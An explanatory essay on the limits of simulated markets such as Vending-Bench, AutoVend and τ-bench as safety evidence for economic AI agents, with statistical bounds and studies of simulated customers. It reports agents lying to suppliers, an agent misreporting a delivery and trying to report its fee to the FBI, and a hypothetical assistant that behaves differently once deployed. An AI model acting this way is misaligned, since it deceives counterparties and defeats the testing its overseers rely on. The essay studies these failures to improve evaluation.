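# Why simulated economies fail as test environments for deployed AI agents

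## What a simulated economy is and how it is used as safety evidence

An economic AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it act in a market. The model produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as emailing a supplier, placing an order, changing a price or making a payment. The results come back to the model as more text, it produces the next action, and this loop can run for months. These agents already shop for consumers and answer customers for retailers, and a few have run small businesses. *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, from the venture capital firm a16z, already advises merchants on how to sell to such agents, combining spending data with more than 11,000 test runs of consumer shopping agents.

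Before such an agent handles real money, its developers often test it in a simulated economy, an artificial market in which software simulates the customers, suppliers, rivals and prices the agent would face. If the agent runs a simulated shop for a simulated year without ruining it or cheating anyone, that is some reason to trust it with a real shop, but a weaker one than it seems.

Simulated economies are a practical way to test agents, partly because they cost little to run. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, reports that a simulated year of shopkeeping costs $104 in model fees for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Months of trading fit into hours of computing. A tester can also rerun the same months from the same starting point,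 or change one condition and keep the rest the same, which is impossible in a real shop. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a software vendor's summary of Andon Labs' work, names the lack of reproducibility as the limitation of purely real-world trials. Mistakes in a simulation also lose no real money. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a network of vending machines, describes an agent that had 2,158 units of a slow-selling product in its warehouse and ordered another 80, which a real company would have had to pay for.

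### Vending-Bench, step by step

*Vending-Bench* is a well-known and fairly simple simulated economy. Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, built it to test whether a language model can stay coherent over a very long run of easy tasks. They also had a safety motive. Many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital, so they wanted to measure that capability. Anthropic, which treated a real shop as the natural next step after the simulation, gives a commercial motive as well, which is that a model is worth more to the economy if it can work for days or weeks without human intervention.

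The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep one vending machine in place. The machine has twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent can read and write email, search the web, and check the bank balance and the storeroom. For physical jobs, it gives instructions to a sub-agent, a second program that can fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. Each use of a tool moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of what sold and a notice of any new mail. It sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history and has to keep notes to retain anything older.

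GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, plays the wholesalers. The agent searches for them and writes to them. If an address belongs to a real company, the simulator looks up facts about that company online, and GPT-4o uses them to write a reply. The reply arrives at the start of the next day. To place an order, the agent must state the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge. The goods arrive in the storeroom a few days later.

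Nobody plays the customers, who exist only as a calculation. For each product GPT-4o generates three numbers, which the simulator then stores: a reference price, a base level of sales, and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales react when the price moves away from the reference. Once a day the simulator works out sales roughly like this:

units sold = base sales × price factor × weekday factor × month factor × weather factor × variety factor, plus random noise

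It rounds the result and caps it between zero and the stock in the machine. A sunny weekend in June therefore sells more than a rainy Monday in February. The variety factor rewards a good range of products and penalises an excessive one, by at most half. Backlund and Petersson describe the price factor in words, and the simplest formula that fits their description is

price factor = 1 − elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price

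In an invented example, a can has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of ten a day, an elasticity of 1.5 and a wholesale cost of $1.00. At $2.00, the machine sells ten cans a day and makes $10.00 over cost. At $2.40, a fifth above the reference price, the price factor is 0.7, so it sells seven cans and makes $9.80. The best price is about $2.17, which yields $10.21. Apart from weather and noise, the reference price, base sales and elasticity determine demand, so an agent that has worked them out can calculate the best price.

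In the original version, a run lasts 2,000 messages or until the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which counts cash in the bank, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, the best result of the nine models. One human volunteer with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the task worked through a chat window for five hours and finished with $844.05.

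Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500, the $2 fee and the sales calculation, but it runs for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores only the final bank balance. It also adds problems that the company had met with its real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries come late, a trusted wholesaler can go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also lists failed deliveries. Version 2 has included dishonest suppliers from the start, so it would be unfair to object that these tests contain only honest and patient counterparties (the people and businesses the agent deals with).

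Scores have risen quickly. An early leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ended its year with $5,478 (Sherwood News, *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*). In the most recent standings, published by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 15 November 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.21, GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,514.70, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628.48. The gap between the top two is smaller than the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs prints beside Astra's average, so a few more runs could easily change their order.

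According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, nearly four times what the leader made. Andon Labs designed the simulation, so this is its estimate of what its own rules allow. The only human result in Backlund and Petersson's paper is the volunteer's $844, which comes from the easier first version.

The other common design tests how an agent handles a conversation instead of how it runs a business. In τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools to read and change a database of orders or bookings. It talks to a simulated customer, a program that plays a buyer or user in a test. In τ-bench this is a language model with private instructions, such as to return one item and exchange another. When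 the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the state that correct handling would have produced and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required, so no person has to judge the dialogue.

### Safety cases, fidelity and validity

Results like these become safety evidence when somebody uses them to support a decision to deploy. The most explicit form of such support is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades. Suppose a vending company wants an agent to handle its ordering and pricing. The company might claim that the agent will not lose more than $5,000 of company money in a year, and offer as evidence the logs of fifty simulated years in which the agent never came close to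 such a loss. It then has to explain why the simulated results should apply to a real year, and saying that the simulation is realistic is too vague to establish this.

The word "realistic" can refer to either fidelity or validity. Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real thing in a stated respect, such as the volume of sales, the tone of customers' emails, or the delay before a delivery. A simulation can have high fidelity in some respects and low fidelity in others. Validity is whether the simulation's results support a particular claim about the real world. It depends on fidelity in the respects that matter to that claim, and high fidelity in other respects does not make up for a gap in those.

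In AutoVend, an agent manages twenty vending machines for 180 simulated days. The simulated customers are based on six months of order records from 99 real machines, which sold 220,128 units. To test the customer model, Shi and colleagues re-estimated it from earlier records only and simulated an eight-week period that those records did not cover. They stocked the simulated machines with the products that 67 real machines had carried in those weeks, then compared simulated sales with actual sales. The results were respectably accurate for a simulated shop. Total volume was within 0.7% of the real figure. Errors for individual machines in individual weeks were much larger, adding up to 47% of sales, but a forecast that simply carried forward each machine's last four weeks did worse, at 56%.

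The comparison used reference prices throughout, however, and that matters because of how price enters the model. A product's pull on customers includes the term

(price ÷ reference price)<sup>−elasticity</sup>

At the reference price the fraction is one, and one raised to any power is one, so the check would have produced the same result with any elasticity. The designers chose elasticities between 2.4 and 3.5 as benchmark settings. With those values, a product priced 20% above its reference loses between 35% and 47% of its pull. With an elasticity of 1.2 it would lose about 20%, and the match with the real sales records would be just as good. Shi and colleagues state that responses to price and to the environment "remain unvalidated by design".

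A company could reasonably cite AutoVend as evidence of roughly how much a given set of shelves will sell at the usual prices, but not as evidence that an agent free to set prices will keep revenue up, because the simulator's evidence for that consists of numbers the designers picked. AutoVend is still a fair benchmark for comparing agents on those terms, since they all face the same invented elasticities. Its finding that four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program is informative about how well they manage stock.

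### What a score leaves out

Benchmark scores are used to rank agents. For that purpose, the simulated world has to be the same for every agent and hard enough to separate good agents from bad ones, but it doesn't have to resemble a real market very closely. Safety evidence has to support claims about how often a harmful outcome happens, how bad it gets, and under what conditions it occurs. An agent's average bank balance is weak evidence for any of these claims.

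In the first Vending-Bench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, more than twice that of the next model. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A buyer comparing averages would pick Sonnet, but a company deciding whether to leave the agent alone with its accounts would most want to know about that run.

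An agent can also do harm while completing its task. ShellBench, a test of everyday errands involving email, calendars and bills, scores safety separately from the result. About 10% of the attempts that got the task broadly right still broke at least one safety requirement, according to UA.News' *Agenci AI nie wykonali ponad jednej trzeciej prób codziennych zadań*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. A leaderboard that counted only finished tasks would have counted those attempts as successes. The logs behind a score can be far more useful to a safety case than the score itself. Andon Labs reads its logs closely, which is how it came to report agents lying to suppliers. Even so, its researchers have conceded, as Inc. Russia reported, that the runs give them individual observations more than a basis for confidently comparing how reliable different models are.

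The small number of runs is part of the reason. Five or six per model is enough for a rough ranking but very few for a claim about rare events. If an agent gets through five independent simulated years without a disaster, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a disaster in as many as 45% of such years. To bring that upper limit below 1%, a tester would need 299 simulated years in a row without a disaster. At Andon Labs' prices, those would cost about $31,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $242,000 with GPT-6 Astra, which a large developer can afford. But the 1% would apply only to simulated years, and running more of them doesn't show that real years are like them.

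## The inference from a simulated pass to safety in deployment

The vending company with fifty clean simulated years wants to conclude that its agent will be safe in a real shop. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes this kind of reasoning as inductive, because it generalises from observed results, and warns that confidence in it depends on how well the test conditions represent and cover the conditions of use. Written out in full, the company's argument has five premises:

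1. The agent caused no serious harm in N simulated runs.
2. Counterparties in deployment behave like the simulated ones.
3. The real market responds to the agent as the simulated market does.
4. Conditions in deployment stay within the range that the runs covered.
5. The agent behaves in deployment as it behaved in the simulation.

Therefore, serious harm in deployment is rare.

Testers can check premise 1 from their logs, but the other premises compare the simulation with the real world.

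In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe what they call a naïve safety case for a coding assistant. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and will then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, it sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning inclined to write insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned assistant does this in 1% of tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% rate has to apply equally in testing and in use, an assumption that is easy to miss. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code only after deployment, it is certain to pass, and a clean record leaves the odds of misalignment even.

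### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 is false if a run contained a serious harm that nobody noticed. Drug trials that report no serious side effects have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. In a simulated shop, a loss of more than $5,000 shows up in the accounts, but a lie to a supplier may appear in only one of several thousand messages.

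Premise 2 is false if real people make different decisions from simulated ones in the same situation. More of them might give up after a slow reply, for example, or claim refunds that the shop doesn't owe them. Researchers have already measured differences between simulated and real customers, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects some of them. An organisation that controls every agent in a system can at least test the actual counterparties, but a shop doesn't control its customers and suppliers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) restricts its guidance to systems controlled by one organisation and excludes open markets.

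Premise 3 is false if sales, prices or rivals react differently to the agent's actions in deployment than in the simulation. For example, if real customers are less sensitive to price than AutoVend's designers assumed, an agent that learned its pricing in AutoVend would set the wrong prices even if everyone it dealt with were honest and polite.

Premise 4 is false once the shop meets something the runs left out, such as a doubling of wholesale costs or a week without a working payment system. This can happen a month after the company deploys the agent, even if the premise was true at deployment.

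Premise 5 is false if being in a test would make the agent act differently on the same information. Kovařík and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The premise could also be false if, after the test, the company installed a newer model, rewrote the agent's instructions, or gave the agent access to a second bank account.

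Even if all five premises hold, the company still has to say what it means by "rare". *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to estimate the number of failures. If one shop-year in a thousand ends in serious harm, a company with 10,000 shops should expect ten cases a year, though a company with one shop may never see a case.

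### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose that each simulated run has the same probability p of serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that all N runs are clean is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/N</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ N

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the simulated harm rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 harmless runs, the bound is 0.1%. If the simulated harm rate were higher than that, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a harmful run.

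Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula to software agents in simulated environments, where about 45 clean episodes put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The same formula gives the 299 clean shop-years needed for a 1% limit.

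The rule depends on assumptions that safety engineers have long made explicit. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists those in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Among other things, the tests must follow the same distribution as real use, the test runs must be independent, and testers must have an adequate way to detect failures. Emergency shutdown systems for nuclear reactors meet the last two requirements fairly easily, because the system resets after each shutdown and the correct response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down.

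A simulated economy meets these conditions less easily. If the testers' checks catch only half of the harmful runs, the upper bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The runs may also not be independent. If a language model invents one set of wholesalers and price elasticities, and the tester reuses them in all 3,000 runs, the 0.1% bound applies only to that market. The agent might cause harm much more often in another market from the same simulator. Testers can fix this by generating a new market for each run. When they can't, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to build doubts about independence into a conservative bound.

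A clean record is still evidence, but its strength depends on how common the harm would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far 520 clean tests should shift someone's beliefs. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the clean record cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same record cuts those odds by only about 23%. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This limit comes from sample size alone, so it would apply even in a perfect simulator.

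### How far the real rate can be from the simulated one

To apply the 0.1% to the real shop, the company needs to know how much the two harm rates could differ. A run's history is the ordered record of every message, price, sale and payment. With the agent in place, each possible history has a probability in the simulator and a probability in the real market. The total variation distance between these two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if no history could occur in both.

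Serious harm is an event like any other. Call it A, the set of all histories in which the agent does serious harm. By the definition of the distance,

|real probability of A − simulated probability of A| ≤ total variation distance

Nobody can measure this distance directly, since that would require the probability of every possible year of trading. But a limit on the difference at each step gives a limit on the whole. Suppose that, after every possible history so far, the real and simulated distributions of what happens next are at most δ apart. Over T steps,

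total variation distance ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>T</sup>

To see why, we can imagine running the two markets side by side and making the same thing happen in both whenever their probabilities allow it. At each step this works with probability at least 1 − δ, so the markets stay identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>T</sup>. Harm can occur in one but not the other only if they have diverged. The argument relies on premise 5 because the agent has to act the same way in both markets for as long as their histories match.

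For a year of daily steps, T is 365. The last column adds the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean runs.

| Largest difference per day (δ) | Bound on the distance over a year | Upper bound on the real harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| 0.0001 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.000003 | 0.11% | 0.21% |

A δ of 0.01 puts the upper bound on the real harm rate at about 97%, which is useless because almost any real rate is compatible with it. This is true even though a simulator with that δ sounds excellent. For example, its supplier might fail to deliver 2% of orders when the real one fails to deliver 3%. Even a δ of 0.0001 leaves a bound about 37 times the simulated harm rate. The requirement is stricter still if each message counts as a step. A *Vending-Bench 2* year has 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a δ of 0.0001 per message gives a bound of between 26% and 45%.

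Reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and reward, has a closely related result called the simulation lemma. Researchers often train or evaluate an agent in an imperfect model of its environment, and the lemma limits how much the agent's expected reward can differ between the model and the real environment. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the lemma in two parts, which correspond to the two steps above. One part bounds the difference in reward by the distance between the distributions of histories, and the other breaks that difference down into errors at each step. If a harmful run earns a reward of 1 and any other run earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of harm.

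Older proofs of the lemma add up the errors from each step, so a daily difference of 0.01 gives an impossible distance of 365% after a year. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which gives the formula used here. They also use a two-state example to prove that their bound on the reward cannot be improved in general. The example translates easily to a shop. Suppose a real shop has a 1% chance each day of a fraud that empties its account, and the simulator is identical except that it contains no such fraud. The fraud would occur in 97% of real years but never in the simulator.

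The condition that δ must hold after every possible history is stricter than necessary. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the agent reaches in the simulator. A tester could therefore sample situations from the agent's simulated runs and compare what the simulated counterparties do next with what real people do. The sample has to come from the agent under test, because different agents reach different situations. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model with 99% average accuracy can still be wrong about one crucial transition, and that an agent trained in the model may learn to seek out that transition repeatedly.

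### The ratio bound

A different bound considers only the harmful histories. Suppose that none of them is more than k times likelier in reality than in the simulator. Adding up their probabilities gives

real probability of A ≤ k × simulated probability of A

If k is 10, a simulated harm rate of at most 0.1% means a real rate of at most 1%. Safety factors in engineering apply the same idea. Differences between the two markets in their harmless histories don't affect this bound. More clean runs tighten it by lowering the upper limit on the simulated harm rate, which k multiplies. The distance term in the total variation bound stays the same however many clean runs the tester collects.

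Bishop and Povyakalo work out a version of this for systems that face several classes of demand, such as different kinds of emergency. In their example, testers run 3,000 failure-free tests, of which only six, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, it is 51 times as common as the testers assumed. Multiplying the original 0.1% bound by 51 gives about 5%, and an exact calculation gives 4%. It takes only 300 more failure-free tests of the rare class to bring the bound down to about 0.2%. A company could likewise run many more simulated years with, say, a dishonest wholesaler.

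Over a long run, though, small differences in likelihood can multiply. If each day's events in a harmful history are 1% more likely in reality than in the simulation, k reaches about 38 after a year. At 10%, k exceeds a million billion. The company therefore needs a k for complete harmful histories, because a small daily error does not guarantee a small k for the year.

No finite k exists if the simulator never produces a harmful move that real people make. The first *Vending-Bench* models customers with a sales formula, so they can only buy or not buy. None of them can collect a drink and then falsely tell the bank that the machine failed to deliver it. Even if real customers do this often enough to ruin a shop, the simulator gives those histories a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any k is still zero. Running the simulator for longer cannot help until somebody adds the missing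 move. When a language model plays the customers, almost any message is possible in principle, but the probability of a particular fraud may be so low that the required k is too large to be useful.

### Differences that do not affect harm

A defender of simulation can fairly object that these bounds describe worst cases. The total variation distance counts every difference between the two markets, and most differences are irrelevant to harm. Dann and colleagues describe an environment with a television showing static. A simulator without the static is poor if it has to reproduce complete histories, but perfect for an agent whose rewards don't depend on the television. They argue that matching complete histories is usually infeasible and unnecessary.

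Real shop customers misspell words. If simulated customers never do, an observer could tell simulated histories from real ones almost every time, so the total variation distance between them is close to one. The agent might still cause serious harm equally often in both. Requiring a small distance between complete histories would therefore rule out nearly every simulated economy, including some very useful ones.

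The objection is right about the bounds, but the company must then show in its safety case that any difference it ignores does not affect the probability of harm. For spelling, it could add mistakes to the simulated customers' emails, keep everything else the same, and check whether the agent's orders, prices and payments change. If they don't, the company has some grounds for dropping spelling from the history and comparing the two markets on what remains. The check is necessary because a language model reads the emails, and odd wording might well affect its decisions. The company cannot dismiss the frequency of false refund claims in this way, since those claims cost money directly.

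*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that checking typical situations is not enough for a property like safety, because a few strong deviations can change the overall verdict. Good behaviour in most situations is little evidence of how an agent will behave in the exceptions.

The company will still have some doubt after these checks, and that doubt can easily matter more than the simulated failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who believes that a failure probability is below y but has a doubt x that this is true. In the worst case, the probability of failure on the next use is

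x + y − xy

Suppose the company accepts the 0.1% figure for simulated years and is 95% confident that it carries over to real ones. In the worst case, serious harm is certain if the figure doesn't carry over, so the probability of serious harm in a real year is about 5.1%. Ten times as many clean simulated years would reduce the 0.1% to 0.01%, but the total would only fall to 5.0%.

This formula is deliberately conservative, because it assumes that the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong. Bishop and colleagues show that the worst-case probability of failure falls quickly as the system operates without failure. If an expert starts with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05%, the worst-case probability is about 1%, and it drops below 0.06% after 50 failure-free demands. But those demands have to be statistically representative of real use, so the company cannot count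 further simulated years while it doubts that they are like real ones.

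## Simulated customers: talking like people and deciding like people

Most of the vending company's customers aren't trying to cheat it. They want a cold drink, a refund or an answer, and some lose interest before they get it. Premise 2 of the company's argument is true only if the simulated customers behave like these people in whatever ways affect the agent's results. In 2026, several researchers tested this by replacing simulated customers with real people, or by comparing simulated customers' behavior with records of real sales.

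### Two ways to resemble a customer

Communicative fidelity is how closely simulated customers talk like real ones, for example in message length, politeness and how much they reveal at once. Decision fidelity is how closely their decisions match those of real customers, including the decision to leave.

Suppose a machine takes a customer's $2 and gives her nothing, and the agent answers her complaint by asking for a photo of the machine. A tester could adjust the simulated customer until her reply reads like a real person's, typos included. But the simulated customer sends the photo, whereas a real one might decide that $2 isn't worth the trouble and never write again. The company couldn't learn from this test how many people its refund procedure drives away, even if the messages look natural.

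Simulated customers can also decide like people without talking like them. The first *Vending-Bench* uses a sales formula for its customers, who write nothing, but with the right elasticities they would buy much as real customers do.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) introduces and defines the term decision fidelity. At any point in a real conversation, the customer's next message has some probability of showing that she is curious, weighing up the purchase or trying to get away. A simulator has decision fidelity if, given the same conversation so far, its next message shows each of these states with the same probability as the real customer's. In the total variation bound, this means that δ is zero for the customer's decisions, even if the simulator's wording differs from hers.

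Chen argues that earlier studies could not test for this because the people in them played customers with an assigned goal. Someone told to book a flight never loses interest in flying. The simulated customer in τ-bench has the same limitation, since it ends the conversation only when it reaches its goal.

### τ-bench with people as the customers

Studies with assigned goals can still show whether an agent copes as well with people as with simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test. Each person read a customer's instructions and then chatted with the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three people attempted each task. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

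The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, with a success rate as high as 77.8%. A company that relied on that figure would expect its agent to fail about 22 out of 100 customers, but it would actually fail about 36.

Zhou and colleagues found four differences in behaviour that could explain this. The first is style. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

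Simulated customers also gave more information up front. In one task, a person playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, had to correct the name after an error, and wasn't sure which order was the right one. That person took eight messages to finish, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, took three.

The third difference is how often customers express doubt. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, but UserLM-8b, a model built to imitate users, hedged in only 3.0%.

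Finally, simulated customers were more accommodating when things went wrong. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human customer said so bluntly and repeatedly, whereas GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and suggested another step the agent could take. This is the least certain of the four findings, because Zhou and colleagues counted such reactions by matching words across whole conversations, without checking whether an error had just occurred.

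To summarise the differences, they built an index from 0 to 100. For each feature of behaviour, it compares the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 48. The index averages the four behaviour scores with two others. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, so newer models won't necessarily close the gap.

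The index's overall score can hide large differences between its parts. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for its reactions to errors but 45.1 for style. Four of the six parts count features of wording, so the index mostly measures how closely simulated customers talk like real ones. A company that cares about customers' decisions should not rely on it.

In one small experiment, telling the simulator to behave more like a person made it a worse substitute for one overall. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Its rate of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But its rate of hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and it showed less emotion. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from those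 with people. The experiment tested only one prompt, so a better one might still work.

Simulated customers can also mislead testers about how satisfied real customers are. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, it scored the agent higher overall than they did, by 18% of the scale. A company that used such ratings to predict complaints would probably expect too few.

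### An error with no constant sign

Simulators don't always overstate an agent's success rate, so a company can't correct their results by subtracting a fixed 14 points. Four simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study, all built specifically to imitate users or human conversation, produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. A simulator can therefore make an agent look worse by playing the customer badly.

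The choice of model to play the customer can change an agent's success rate, even among capable general-purpose models. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks during its training, which could explain some of the difference.

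Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed, and had people play the customer in these 18 tasks with the same agent.

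Their calibration error measures how far the two sets of success rates differ, whichever is higher:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human attempts at that level × |success with people − success with simulator|)

For participants in the United States, it came to 15.1 percentage points. The simulator understated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people. It overstated success on moderately difficult tasks, where the agent's success rate was 60% with the simulator and 39.0% with people.

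These errors largely cancel out in the average. The average simulated success rate is 50% by design, because each level has the same number of tasks, and the rate with people in the United States was 45.2%. Someone who saw only this gap of about 5 points might think the simulator nearly accurate.

Chance probably explains some of the pattern. An agent with a 15% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row 44% of the time, so some tasks at the hardest level were probably not as hard as they looked. But chance doesn't easily explain the gap at 60%. The agent's average with this simulator across all retail tasks was about 68%, so with more runs the success rate on the tasks at this level should have risen towards that average. With only three tasks per level, however, the size of each gap could easily change with a different selection of tasks.

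The errors also differ between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white American speakers of Standard American English, and the calibration error was 11.7. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded in 39.4%, and the error was 20.3. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively, although the second comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The company therefore can't assume that a correction worked out on one group will suit another.

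Conversations with simulated customers also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer's own mistakes and misunderstandings were the most common cause. A developer who worked only from simulated failures might improve how the agent carries out clear requests and neglect how it handles unclear ones.

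### Customers who lose interest

To test decisions, researchers need customers who have something at stake. Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations, and Chen cut those off at the first payment so that later messages could not reveal the outcome.

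The main test used 374 conversations. At up to three points in each one, Chen gave a language model the real conversation so far, along with a profile of the customer, and had it write the customer's next message. The real customer and the simulated one were therefore answering the same sales agent after the same history. A second model then placed both messages on a scale:

0 = resisting, 1 = exploring, 2 = engaging, 3 = considering, 4 = deciding

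The bias is the simulated message's position minus the real one's, so a positive number means that the simulated customer seems keener to buy.

| Simulated customer | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Claude, told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude matched the eventual buyers closely but made the non-buyers too keen. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. The share of messages that weighed up the purchase was 21.9% for real non-buyers and 40.1% for simulated ones, while the share on the point of buying was 4.3% for both. Where one real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated parent asked about the price. Chen attributes this to developers training language models to be helpful and responsive, and to the training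 data containing few examples of people drifting away.

With buyers and non-buyers in their real proportions, customers weigh up the purchase in roughly 42% of simulated messages, compared with 25% of real ones. The average δ for customers' decisions is therefore at least about 0.17, far above the 0.01 per day that was already enough to make the total variation bound useless over a year.

Chen also told Claude that the customer may be uninterested, impatient or evasive. This made the simulated customers more resistant, but the gap between the two biases barely shrank, from 0.30 to 0.29. A simulator with decision fidelity should show no bias in either group, so Chen concludes that the prompt only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers.

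That standard is too strict. Suppose half of a hundred customers at the same point in the same conversation are losing interest, and those customers are less likely to pay. A perfect simulator would write uninterested replies half the time, but it would have no information about which customers would pay. Once the replies were sorted by outcome, they would therefore look too keen for the non-buyers and not keen enough for the buyers.

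The simulator with the extra instruction shows this pattern. Weighted by the real numbers of buyers and non-buyers, its overall bias is only about +0.02, compared with +0.31 for the ordinary prompt. So the instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks. The evidence is stronger that simulated customers were too interested overall without the instruction.

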